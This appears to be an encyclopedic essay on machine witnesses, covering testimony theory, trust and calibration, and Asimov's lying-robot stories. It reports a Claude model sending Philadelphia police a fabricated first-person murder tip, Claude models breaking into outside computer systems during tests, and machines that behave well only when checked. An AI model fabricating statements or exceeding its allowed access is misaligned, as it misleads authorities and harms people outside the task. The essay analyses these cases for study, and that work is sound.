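# Machines as Witnesses: How People Question Machines and Judge What They Say

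## What is a machine witness?

A machine witness is a robot, computer program or language model whose output people take as an account of what happened or what is true. (Language models, such as those behind chatbots, are programs trained on text to produce text.) A car's crash recorder, a roadside breath tester and a chatbot that someone asks about a drug's side effects can all be machine witnesses. Researchers study how far people believe the output and how often it is right, two questions that are easy to confuse.

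In July 2026 a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the police a false statement about a murder. It was running an automated test in which it had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which has a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. In its message, the model offered possible information about the case, wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and asked the police to get in touch.

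The tip's central claim could not have been true, because a language model has never been on a street in Philadelphia and the web page had no description of a perpetrator for anyone to match. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) takes the detail about the missing description from the company's own account. The model also left the name and contact fields empty, so a detective would have had nobody to call.

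Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of the tip only in October, when Anthropic told them about it. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Officials did not explain why it went to spam, and no homicide investigator ever had to decide whether to believe it, so the case does not show people recognizing that a machine's claim was false.

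On whether the tip was a lie, Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone. The company added that further analysis might change this view. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The police complained of an AI system "presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person". Both descriptions can be correct, since Anthropic was describing what the model was doing and the police were describing what a reader of the tip would have seen.

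In philosophy, testimony is a statement offered to others as true, which they may believe because the speaker said it. It includes a neighbour's remark about the weather as well as an oath in court. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can testify at all, but the tip had the form of testimony, since it was written in the first person and past tense and claimed that the writer had seen something. It was not the only document of this sort. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, relays a newspaper report that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of all such cases as "minimal".

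### Recorders, analysers and speakers

The Philadelphia episode involved more than one machine witness. The police know that the tip arrived at 11:27 p.m. because a computer logged it. If a filtering program applied the spam label, as is usual on such sites, then that program was a machine witness too. These outputs are produced differently, so they go wrong in different ways.

A recorder stores what its sensors or software register, with little interpretation. Examples include server logs and the event data recorder in a modern car, which keeps speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash. Recorders fail in fairly simple ways, such as a slow clock, a drifting sensor, or a log that nobody set to keep an entry that later matters.

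An analyser uses a measurement to calculate something that nobody measured. Many breath testers measure the alcohol in a driver's breath and multiply it by a fixed ratio, commonly 2,100 to 1, to estimate the alcohol in the blood. The actual ratio varies from person to person, so a device in perfect working order can display the wrong figure for a particular driver. When a sample contains a mixture of several people's DNA, DNA software calculates how much more probable the laboratory's data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if the suspect had not. Statisticians call the result a likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 means that the data are no evidence either way. The result depends on assumptions about how DNA mixes and degrades, so a program with different assumptions may produce a different ratio from the same sample.

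A speaker composes statements in ordinary language and can usually take follow-up questions. Chatbots and talking robots are speakers. A speaker's sentence may be based on a record or a measurement, or on neither, and it can read exactly the same either way. The Philadelphia tip is awkward because "I recall seeing" is how a person reports a memory, and the model could produce the phrase without having one.

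The labels describe a device's role in a particular case, so they can change from one case to the next. Suppose an insurer asks a chatbot to summarise the data from a car's crash recorder. The summary can be wrong because the recorder was wrong or because the chatbot misreported accurate data, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell which.

### The world, the machine itself, another machine

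The subject of the question also matters. Someone who asks a chatbot when the last bus leaves is asking about the world, and can check the answer against a timetable. Someone who asks the chatbot whether it really opened the web page it just cited is asking for a self-report, a machine's statement about its own workings, past actions or abilities. The user often has nothing to check a self-report against, although the company that runs the chatbot may have a log. Someone who pastes in another program's translation and asks whether it is any good is asking for a peer report, a statement by one machine about another.

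Investigators already rely on peer reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during security tests. To find out whether there had been others, the company first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did in a given run) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that remained, and the search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

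No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so the finding that they contained no incidents beyond the four already known rests largely on a machine's report about machines. The machine found those four again, which is some evidence that it is reliable, but four is too small a test to show how many unknown incidents a reviewer of this kind would miss. An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set of runs that turned out to include the fourth incident.

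Claude's review of Claude is better described as a peer report than a self-report, because the reviewing model had only a transcript to go on, much as an outsider would. The same incidents show how a self-report can be wrong without any deceit. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. If someone had asked one of these models at the start of a run whether it was online, "no" would have been false, even though it matched everything in the model's instructions.

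### Being believed and being right

**Credibility** is how believable a source seems to the people who hear it, and **reliability** is how often the source is right. A confident stranger may be credible without being very reliable. People may also ignore a reliable smoke alarm because it is badly designed. Reliability also varies with the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that your friends are probably very reliable about which music they like, and less reliable about politics. Asking whether a chatbot is reliable therefore requires specifying the subject.

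**Trust** is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a source will get things right or do what it should, while **reliance** is acting on what the source puts out. People often have one without the other. A nurse whose hospital requires a dosage calculator relies on it every shift, but may distrust it enough to redo the sums by hand. Many philosophers define trust more narrowly and say that we trust only what could betray us. On this view, people merely rely on their calculators, whatever they feel about them.

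People can trust the same source too much or too little. Suppose a chatbot lists shops as open on a public holiday, and 80 per cent of them are. Driving to a closed shop wastes 30 minutes, so driving without calling first wastes 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average. Calling tells you for certain whether a shop is open. The call takes 3 minutes for one shop, which answers at once, and 10 minutes for another, which keeps callers waiting. It is therefore worth calling only the first shop. But people act on how accurate they believe the chatbot is, and the table shows the results for three people who each visit both shops.

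| Believed accuracy | Expected waste, as the person sees it | Calls the quick shop? | Calls the slow shop? | True average cost for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3 minutes | No | No | 6 + 6 = 12 minutes |
| 80% | 6 minutes | Yes | No | 3 + 6 = 9 minutes |
| 50% | 15 minutes | Yes | Yes | 3 + 10 = 13 minutes |

People who trust too much do about as badly as people who trust too little. Someone with the right amount of trust still checks some answers and not others, depending on how hard they are to check. For example, someone who has the 80 per cent exactly right checks one shop but not the other.

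**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of the hundred days to which they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. A well-calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily right often. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads is well calibrated, but can call only about half the tosses correctly.

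Calibration is still useful, as the slow shop shows. Suppose the chatbot marks 60 of every 100 listings as certain, and all 60 are correct. It marks the other 40 as even odds, and 20 of those are correct. Its overall accuracy is still 80 per cent, but you now know better where its mistakes are likely to be. You can make the 10-minute call only for the doubtful 40, which takes 400 minutes per hundred trips, whereas you would lose 600 by driving to all hundred without calling.

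**Truth-default** is the tendency to take statements as honest unless something prompts suspicion. If a passer-by tells you that the station is second on the left, you turn left, usually without wondering whether it is a trick. Whether people are entitled to trust others in this way is a separate question, on which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main camps. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that we have a presumptive right to believe what people tell us unless there is reason for doubt.

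Critics of reductionism often point to cases like that of a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to a hotel and seems perfectly justified in believing the answer. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey challenges the critics' own view with a case in which you see aliens drop a notebook containing a report, in what appears to be English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would still be odd because you have no idea what aliens use notebooks for.

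An unfamiliar chatbot resembles both the stranger and the aliens. It answers politely and to the point, as the stranger does, but someone meeting one for the first time knows about as little about its habits as about the aliens'. People's truth-default developed with human speakers and serves them fairly well with strangers. Whether it serves them well with machines depends on how reliable the machines are.

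**Anthropomorphism** is attributing human feelings, motives or character to something that is not human. A driver who complains that the satnav "wants" to go through the town centre is doing this, and it is mostly harmless. It does more damage when it gives people a reason to believe a machine. A user may accept a chatbot's answer about bus times because the chatbot seems kind, but kindness is poor evidence of accuracy, even in people. Anthropomorphism can also give people a bad reason to disbelieve a machine. Calling the Philadelphia model a liar assumes that it wished to deceive, which the known facts do not establish and which nobody needs to assume to reject the tip.

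### Who studies machine witnesses

The research spans several disciplines that study different things. Philosophers of testimony ask when a hearer is entitled to believe. Psychologists and communication researchers measure belief. They ask people to rate how credible a source seems, record which of two informants a person (often a small child) sides with, and see how far someone changes an estimate after hearing advice. Engineers and psychologists who study how people work with robots and automated equipment focus more on reliance, counting how often people follow an alarm, override a recommendation or stop to check.

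Computer scientists mostly work on accuracy. They check a model's answers against known truths, compare its stated confidence with its accuracy, and test its self-reports against logs or the computations inside it. A psychologist's study may measure how many people believe a robot, but that figure and an accuracy score can't be inferred from each other. Forensic scientists estimate error rates for particular instruments, such as breath testers. Legal scholars ask which machine outputs a court should admit, and what the other side may demand to see before a jury hears them.

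## How did Asimov's stories pose the problem of questioning robots about robots?

Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer, began writing robot stories in 1939, long before anyone could question a talking machine. In several of these stories, people have to work out what happened from the account of a robot that has a reason to lie.

Asimov's robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first spelled out in *Runaround* (1942). A robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The manufacturer builds the laws into the robot's brain. None of them mentions honesty, so a robot will lie if the laws require it.

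Some readers of the stories went on to build machines. Asimov says in *The Complete Robot* that Joseph Engelberger, founder of the industrial robot maker Unimation, became interested in robots by reading the stories as a student in the 1940s. The Los Angeles Times' *Isaac Asimov*, a tribute from the week he died, also names Engelberger and says that the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis grew up on Asimov's fiction. Neither account connects the stories with research on whether to believe machines.

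### "Mirror Image"

"Mirror Image" (1972) opens with R. Daneel Olivaw visiting Elijah Baley, a detective on Earth. Daneel is a robot who looks human and has worked with Baley before (the R. stands for robot). Daneel's starship is taking two mathematicians to a conference on the planet Aurora, and each accuses the other of stealing his idea.

Alfred Barr Humboldt is more than 260 years old and one of the three most eminent mathematicians in the galaxy. He says he thought of a new technique shortly before boarding, explained it to Gennao Sabbat on the ship, heard Sabbat praise it, and then found Sabbat about to submit the same paper. Sabbat, a rising talent not yet fifty, tells the same story word for word with the names swapped. Each says he did the work in his head, so there are no dated notes. A "psychic probe" could settle the matter, but both men are too proud to waive their right to a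 hearing before fellow scholars. The captain wants an answer before landing. Even a confession might not reassure him, because an innocent man might confess to spare science a scandal.

Each man has a robot servant. R. Preston, who attended the conversation, backs Humboldt, and R. Idda backs Sabbat. The robots are the same model, have each served for 22 years, and agree on everything except who said what. Daneel assures Baley that an honest misunderstanding is impossible and that one of them must be lying. Daneel is a machine witness too, because nearly everything Baley knows about the case, including the transcripts, comes from Daneel's report about the other two robots.

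The mathematicians are Spacers, settlers of other planets who look down on Earth's people. They refuse to talk to an Earth detective but let him question the robots over a video link. Idda agrees that it would lie to protect Sabbat's reputation. It denies having done so, but admits that it would also deny it if it had, so the denial is worthless. Baley then argues that Sabbat is young enough to live down a disgrace, whereas Humboldt would lose the work of centuries and have no time to recover. After a long pause, Idda says that its evidence was a lie and that the idea was Humboldt's.

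Daneel takes this as a confession. Baley points out that he has just given the robot a reason to protect Humboldt. Idda would now say the same words whether it had been lying for Sabbat and switched to the truth, or had been telling the truth and switched to a lie.

Preston hears the same questions and then the opposite argument, that Humboldt's achievements would outlive one lapse but Sabbat would lose his whole future. Preston pauses, begins "My evidence was as I", and shuts down.

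Baley reasons that an innocent owner needs to give no orders, because his robot will tell the truth anyway, while a thief would probably order his robot to lie. A truthful robot could therefore switch to a lie with some hesitation, but a lying robot that tried to switch to the truth would be fighting an order and might burn out. Preston burned out, so Humboldt was the thief. When the captain confronts him, Humboldt confesses. He had been counting on Sabbat to give way and let him have one last triumph.

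### What the shutdown proved

Daneel then asks whether the theory could be the wrong way round. Perhaps robots move easily from a lie to the truth but with difficulty from the truth to a lie, in which case Preston had been truthful and Humboldt was innocent. Baley concedes that he could have argued it that way. He had suspected Humboldt before he spoke to either robot. He had reasoned that a young man with a brilliant idea would take it to an elder he revered, but an old master would hardly consult a junior, and that a man whose powers are fading has more reason to steal. He had then interpreted the robots' reactions to fit his suspicion.

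So the shutdown proved only that the two robots had reacted differently. That difference may have had nothing to do with lying, because the robots heard different arguments, and the ruin of a young man's future may be harder on a robot than the ruin of an old man's past. Preston's unfinished sentence doesn't support Baley's case either, because it sounds more like the start of "as I stated" than of a confession.

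Baley could also have accused Humboldt if Idda had shut down instead, by borrowing Daneel's theory. Since he would have taken a shutdown by either robot as proof of Humboldt's guilt, the shutdown was not evidence against Humboldt. It did work as a bluff, since it was "dramatic enough to break down the guilty man". The confession later gave Baley's theory some support by showing that the robot that shut down had been the liar, but that is only one observation, and Baley had none when he made the accusation.

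### The arithmetic of conflicting witnesses

Likelihood ratios show how much a questioner can learn in a case like this. Suppose that robots A and B contradict each other, that exactly one of them is lying, and that you start at even odds. You update those odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing these two stories if A lied divided by the probability of hearing them if B lied. If each robot backs its owner whatever happened, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. They would also stay even if ten more equally loyal servants backed one side.

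Suppose a question makes a lying robot falter 60 per cent of the time and a truthful one 20 per cent of the time. Suppose also that, once you know which robot lied, learning whether one faltered doesn't change the probability that the other did.

| What the questioner sees | Chance if A lied | Chance if B lied | Ratio | Probability that A lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A falters | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 6 | 86% |
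| Only B falters | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 1/6 | 14% |
| Both falter | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 1 | 50% |
| Neither falters | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 1 | 50% |

If only one robot falters, the odds that it lied are 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent, so accusing it is a mistake about one time in seven. The question doesn't help identify the liar in 44 per cent of cases.

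The result no longer holds if loyalty rather than lying makes a robot falter. Suppose any devoted robot falters 60 per cent of the time when someone invites it to harm its owner, whether or not it has been lying. The chance that only A falters is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 whichever robot lied, so the ratio is 1. Or suppose that A is more devoted than B, and that A falters 60 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, whoever lied. The chance is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 either way, and the ratio is again 1. In this second case, you would learn only which robot is more attached to its owner.

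Daneel's theory reverses the result. If truthful robots falter 60 per cent of the time and liars 20 per cent, A is six times as likely to be the only one to falter if it is honest as if it is lying, so A is probably honest. For someone who finds Baley's theory and Daneel's equally plausible, the probability that only A falters is the average of 0.48 and 0.08, or 0.28, whichever robot lied, so they learn nothing from it. Even someone who thinks Baley's theory three times as likely as Daneel's can be only 68 per cent sure that A lied. Before questioning Preston and Idda, Baley needed to know how robots behave when they lie, and he could have learned that only from robots that somebody already knew to be lying or telling the truth.

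The likeness between the two robots could have helped identify the liar, though Daneel regrets it because it leaves no obvious differences to go on. Suppose that any question that unsettles a truthful robot of this model also unsettles a lying one. If a question leaves B calm, it would not have unsettled a truthful A. So if it unsettles A, A is the liar. This works only if both robots are equally loyal and hear the same question, but Baley gave them different arguments.

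### One liar among sixty-three

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), collected in *I, Robot* (1950), a research base uses a few robots with a weakened First Law, which forbids them to harm people but does not require them to rescue anyone. An exasperated physicist swears at one and tells it to lose itself, so it hides among 62 ordinary robots that look just like it. The general in charge asks all 63 whether they have worked at the base, and they all deny it.

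Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robopsychologist, spends five hours interviewing 63 robots, one of which is lying, and notices no difference between them. A colleague analyses their wording and response times and finds nothing either. Calvin says that a small irregularity in a graph would be no use to her anyway. She has a point, because if a symptom appeared in 60 per cent of liars and 20 per cent of truthful robots, it would pick out about 13 of the 63, and each of those would have less than a 5 per cent chance of being the liar.

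Calvin turns to tests of behaviour. A weight drops towards a seated man, and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment. Ordinary robots cannot help rushing to save him, and the hidden robot fakes the same reaction. Calvin then tells the robots that deadly electric cables lie between them and the man, expecting only the hidden robot to stay put. None of them moves. In separate interviews they explain that dying on the way would have saved nobody, and that one of them had suggested this the night before. It was the hidden robot, but the robot Calvin asks does not know which one it was.

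For the last test, Calvin keeps the robots from talking to each other. She tells them that lethal gamma rays will cross the room, then uses harmless infrared. Ordinary robots of this model can detect radiation but cannot tell one kind from another. The hidden robot learned to do so at the base, so it alone starts forward. It expects the others to do the same and does not think to fake ignorance, so its action reveals what it knows. Her colleague had suggested quizzing the robots on gamma rays, but Calvin refused because the hidden robot could deny knowing the answers.

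### A robot that pleases and a robot that keeps silent

In "Liar!", first printed in Astounding Science-Fiction in 1941, a manufacturing fault produces Herbie, a robot that reads minds. Herbie counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they hope to hear. It tells Calvin that a colleague loves her, and it tells Peter Bogert, an ambitious mathematician, that the director has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. The comparable tendency in language models is called sycophancy. The experts believe Herbie because it can read minds, but that ability only gives them reason to think it knows the truth, not that it will tell them. Herbie would give the same welcome answer whether or not it was true, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

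Calvin finds out when her colleague announces that he is marrying someone else. Bogert and the director find out by questioning Herbie together. Either answer would hurt one of the men, so the robot falls silent. Calvin then keeps insisting that Herbie will hurt them whether or not it tells them what went wrong in its construction, and the robot collapses.

In "Galley Slave" (1957), a robot sits in court but cannot give evidence. Simon Ninheimer, a sociology professor, sues the manufacturer for $750,000 because its proofreading robot, Easy, altered his book so that it misrepresented other scholars. He testifies that Easy said it made the changes to spare people harm. The law treats a robot as "incompetent as a witness", so the judge hears Easy's supposed explanation only from Ninheimer, who stands to gain from it. Calvin is sure that Ninheimer ordered Easy to make the changes and then to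 keep silent, because Easy hesitates more as questions get closer to the subject. But only the manufacturer's staff can interpret the hesitations, and its lawyer expects the judge to discount their interpretation as biased.

Ninheimer gives himself away when Easy interrupts his testimony and he angrily denounces the robot for disobeying his order to keep quiet. Calvin tells him afterwards that Easy had been about to lie for him by saying that it had acted alone, because losing the case would harm him. If the court had heard and believed that evidence, Ninheimer might have won.

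### Where language models differ from Asimov's robots

Asimov's investigators reason from fixed laws. In "Galley Slave", one of the manufacturer's scientists says that nobody knows what is impossible to a human mind, but "We do know what is really impossible to a robot." Nobody can say the same of a language model, because training and written instructions only make some behaviour more likely and some less. Developers cannot deduce from either what a model must have done in a given case.

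The stories also assume that a robot is one individual with a lasting memory. The Preston whom Baley questions is the same robot that was in the room. A company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, and the copy that answers today usually has no access to what another copy did last week unless someone supplies a log or saved notes. Without them, it can only guess. But investigators can put the same question to fresh copies a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, whereas Baley had one chance with Preston. By setting up the lies themselves, they can also measure how often a model falters when it is lying and when it is not, instead of assuming rates of 60 and 20 per cent.

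The assumption that fails most plainly is that a machine with conflicting instructions will visibly break down. A language model usually keeps producing fluent text, whether it follows one instruction and ignores the other or points out the conflict. It can apologize or write "let me think" whether or not its answer is true, and a slow reply may only mean that the servers are busy.

Calvin's infrared test carries over better because it works even if the liar shows no symptoms. A tester can give a model some information, ask whether the model has it, and then set a task that a model with that information would do differently. If the model denies having the information but acts on it, the tester has caught a false self-report without judging how sincere the denial sounded.

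## Is what a machine says testimony?

Calvin caught the hidden robot by watching its movements and disregarding what it said, much as she would treat an instrument. People mostly learn from each other by believing what someone tells them. Philosophers who ask whether machines can testify want to know which of these two ways of learning fits a machine that talks.

In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) illustrate the difference between relying on a device and relying on a speaker. Sam takes his daughter's temperature, and the thermometer reads 38.2°C. He asks Penny whether the clinic is open, and she says it is. According to the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, Sam alone is responsible for his belief about the temperature. The thermometer's makers may have vouched for it in general, but nobody vouched for that reading, so his belief is only as good as his own reasons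 for relying on the device. Penny did vouch for what she said, so if she spoke carelessly, Sam's belief that the clinic is open is worse supported than he thinks, through no fault of his own.

Another philosopher, Ernest Sosa, thinks the two cases are alike. He argues that we learn from both speakers and thermometers because they indicate the truth with some regularity. Freiman and Miller object that people say too many false things for this to explain how we learn from them. They add that instruments stay reliable only because people maintain them, and that even standard time is an average from several atomic clocks that tick at slightly different rates. The second objection does little to weaken Sosa's view, because a clock can be accurate even if people have to maintain it.

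A chatbot falls somewhere between the thermometer and Penny. It answers in sentences, as she does, but usually nobody has vouched for the particular answer.

### Three theories of one answer

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. Global reductionists, one of two kinds described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Critics object that nobody has time to check enough testimony, and that it covers too many subjects to have a single level of reliability. Both objections apply equally to chatbots, whose answers range from museum opening hours to medical advice.

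Local reductionists ask only for reasons to believe this speaker on this occasion. You might have such reasons if you had asked the chatbot whether a dozen local museums and shops were open, gone to each one, and found that it was right. These reasons would not be very strong, because a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time would pass all twelve checks about 7 per cent of the time. You also could not simply cite the company's published accuracy score, because that is testimony too.

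Non-reductionists hold that you are entitled to believe what people tell you unless you have reason to doubt it. If this rule also covers chatbots, you are entitled to believe the museum answer even if it is the first answer a chatbot has ever given you. You might know that chatbots sometimes make things up, but people do too, and non-reductionists do not treat that as a reason to doubt every stranger.

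Whether the rule covers chatbots depends on why it holds for people. One argument, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, is that God or nature has disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. Developers may train a chatbot to tell the truth, but you would have to find out how well they had succeeded, which means looking for positive reasons to trust it, as reductionists recommend.

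The third theory is the assurance view. When a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, she invites you to trust her and guarantees that what she says is true. On this view, her guarantee justifies your belief, but not as evidence. A fingerprint is evidence even if nobody meant to leave it, whereas a guarantee has to be intentional. If a chatbot has no intentions, it cannot guarantee that the museum is closed, so its answer is only evidence, like the thermometer's reading.

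In the usual objection, Evelyn overhears what your friend tells you about the shop. Your friend has guaranteed nothing to Evelyn, but if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, her belief about the shop seems just as good as yours. A chatbot's user may therefore lose nothing by having no guarantee. The comparison isn't perfect, since your friend may have been careful about what she said because she was giving somebody her word.

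Whether the museum answer is testimony matters most to non-reductionists, because on their view it can decide whether you may believe a chatbot before you know anything about its record. Reductionists want positive reasons for believing thermometers and people alike, so the label changes little for them.

### The case against machine testimony

Most philosophers of testimony hold that only persons testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that this view assumes a testifier must intend to testify, be subject to norms, and be something that people can trust.

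Jennifer Lackey, who devised the cases of Evelyn and the alien notebook, limits testimony to persons because they have intentions, desires and motives. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", although she grants that passengers can rely on them just as well after learning that nobody is speaking. But Lackey also holds that a speaker can testify without intending to inform anyone, as long as the audience reasonably takes the words to convey information. One example is Sylvia Plath's diaries, which she did not write for the public. In another of Lackey's cases, a creationist teacher explains evolution from the textbook without believing it, and her pupils still learn it from her. The philosopher Billy Wheeler asks why an instrument can't testify if a testifier need not believe what she says.

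These cases only partly support his argument about machines. The teacher does not believe the lesson but intends to inform her class. Plath was not writing for the public but presumably meant what she wrote. Each case lacks only one ingredient of ordinary testimony, whereas a chatbot may lack all of them.

The second assumption is Goldberg's. He says that when a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, never the computer. Freiman and Miller report Wheeler's reply, which compares testimony to the sale of a stolen diamond. Jim steals the diamond, and Jill buys it from him without asking questions. Both do wrong, but they break different rules, and Jim's guilt as a thief does not pass to Jill. Wheeler argues that speakers and hearers likewise answer to different norms, and that only the hearer's conduct affects whether the hearer's belief is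 justified. If so, the fact that a machine answers to no norms would not affect whether a person is justified in believing it.

The diamond example can also count against his view. Under English and American law, Jill generally does not own a diamond that Jim stole, even if she bought it in good faith, so what she gets from Jim depends on how he got the diamond. Perhaps what a hearer gets from a speaker also depends on how the speaker got it, as Goldberg thinks.

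Freiman and Miller reply that a testifier need not vouch for the content of a message. In their example, a policeman on patrol wants to know how his wife Betty is, so he asks a paperboy. The question passes through a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour to Betty, and "She's fine" comes back the same way. The paperboy vouches only for passing the message on accurately, yet he has surely told the policeman something.

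But the chain starts with Betty, who does vouch for it. When a chatbot repeats a notice on the museum's website, whoever wrote the notice plays Betty's role. There may be no particular person whose statement a chatbot is passing on when it composes its answer from patterns in its training text.

The third assumption relies on the narrow sense of trust, due largely to Annette Baier, in which we trust only what could betray us. Freiman accepts this and treats trust in a machine as trust in the people behind it, much as someone who trusts a bridge trusts its builders and the people who maintain it. This account fits bridges better than chatbots, because engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear, while a chatbot's developers cannot foresee most of what it will say.

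### Quasi-testimony and AI-testimony

Freiman and Miller propose a middle category, **quasi-testimony**. A machine's output qualifies if it is in language, its designers made it come across much like human testimony, and it follows a norm borrowed from, or similar to, one for human testimony in the same setting. An airport announcement and the date stamp on a photograph both qualify. The photograph itself and the trace from a heart monitor don't, because neither is in language.

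The "quasi" marks four differences from people. They wrote that machines cannot be playful, cannot leave their scripts, make errors that no person would make, and lack moral worth. Their example of such an error is a driver whose card was automatically charged $81 billion for a tank of petrol. They expected these differences to last for as long as machines were digital and ran on code, but accepted that they might turn out to be wrong. At least the first two differences no longer hold, because language models run on code and can make jokes and change subject without a script. They can also point out that an $81 billion charge for petrol must be a mistake, though they still make some errors that people would not. Whether machines have moral worth is still disputed, but that question matters more to how people should treat a machine than to whether they should believe it.

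The definition has a problem with bad testimony. The Philadelphia tip read like a witness's statement, but it was based on nothing, so it conformed to no norm of testimony and the definition, taken strictly, excludes it. Yet false testimony is the kind we most need a word for, and we still call it testimony when a person invents a sighting.

Freiman later proposed **AI-testimony**. On his definition, a person gains knowledge of a claim by AI-testimony under four conditions:

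- The system's output states the claim, or the person can infer the claim from it.
- An AI generates the output, and algorithms deliver it with no other human directly involved.
- The person experiences it much as they would experience a human telling them the same thing.
- The claim is true.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays recorded instructions and a phone that reads out your brother's text message. The museum answer passes, as long as the museum really is closed. The definition does not require the chatbot to have intentions or deserve trust. Freiman leaves responsibility for the answer with the "many hands" that helped produce it, and does not try to divide it among them.

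The conditions do not mention reliability, which is a serious gap. Suppose the chatbot guessed correctly that the museum was closed. It would meet all four conditions, but hardly any philosopher would say you knew the museum was closed. Freiman could add a condition that the system be reliable. Reliability would then explain why you knew the museum was closed, while the resemblance to human speech would explain only why you believed it.

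### Wheeler's argument from deception

In *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, Wheeler (2020) argues that some robots testify in the full sense. He starts from reliabilism, roughly the view that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Instruments and speakers can both be reliable, so a reliabilist needs some other way to tell them apart. Wheeler answers that only testifiers can deceive. Since engineers can design robots to deceive, he concludes that those robots are testifiers.

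Freiman and Miller give his reasons for choosing deception. One is that members of a community of inquirers sometimes need to mislead or hold things back, as scientists do when they race to publish. The other is that people can trust a speaker, rather than merely rely on it, only if they know it could deceive them.

The obvious reply is that the designer is the one deceiving people. Freiman and Miller mention call centres where a recorded voice may tell you that you are third in line when you are not, because the designers want you to keep waiting. Carmakers also set speedometers to read slightly high, but few people would conclude that a speedometer testifies. Wheeler's argument requires a machine that works out for itself when a false statement would serve its goal. A speedometer can't do that, but a language model might, and researchers can test whether one does.

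The ability to deceive matters in practice, whatever we call it. A faulty thermometer is just as faulty while you are checking it, but a source that can deceive may behave well only when someone is checking. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them, so the test results were poor evidence of how much the cars polluted on the road. Similarly, a good record on checked answers is weaker evidence about unchecked ones if the source can detect which answers will be checked. This gives reliabilists a reason to put deceptive machines in a separate class, but it would not be a class of testifiers, because it would include the Volkswagens.

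### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach the opposite conclusion. They start from the "responsibility gap", a familiar problem in the ethics of AI. When a machine does harm, it cannot be morally responsible, and the people around it may have had too little control to deserve blame.

They then take from the philosopher Robert Brandom the idea that asserting something is an act that commits you to defending the claim with reasons and behaving accordingly. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't know that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run, and so cannot really mean it. If assertion requires responsibility, and machines cannot bear responsibility, then machines cannot assert anything, and their output is "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for it.

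Calling what a machine says "worthless" is too strong, as another of Brandom's examples shows. A parrot has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot asserts nothing, but Brandom agrees that you can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady accept that someone with a record of sound judgement may vouch for a machine after seeing it work reliably over time, even if nobody can fully explain how it works. But that person is relying on the machine's record, which is already evidence.

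Part of their argument is also out of date. They write that ChatGPT can say that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light, or be responsible if it fails to. Driverless cars stop at red lights, and language models now carry out long tasks on computers, so some machines can act on what they say. The point about responsibility is unaffected, because it does not depend on how capable the machine is.

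The Philadelphia tip shows the difficulty of finding someone to answer for a machine's claim. If a neighbour had sent it, a detective could have asked what the neighbour saw, and a neighbour who had made it up might have faced charges. Because a model sent it, the detective had nobody to go back to, and nobody at Anthropic had vouched for it. Courts face a similar difficulty, which is one reason for the proposal to treat AI statements as hearsay.

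Holding somebody responsible anyway may be unfair. A doctor who has to sign off a program's diagnosis may have no way to check it. Sparrow and Flenady also note that a military system that only lists targets is no less troubling than one that fires, if soldiers routinely attack whatever is on the list.

### Modelling machines as testifiers

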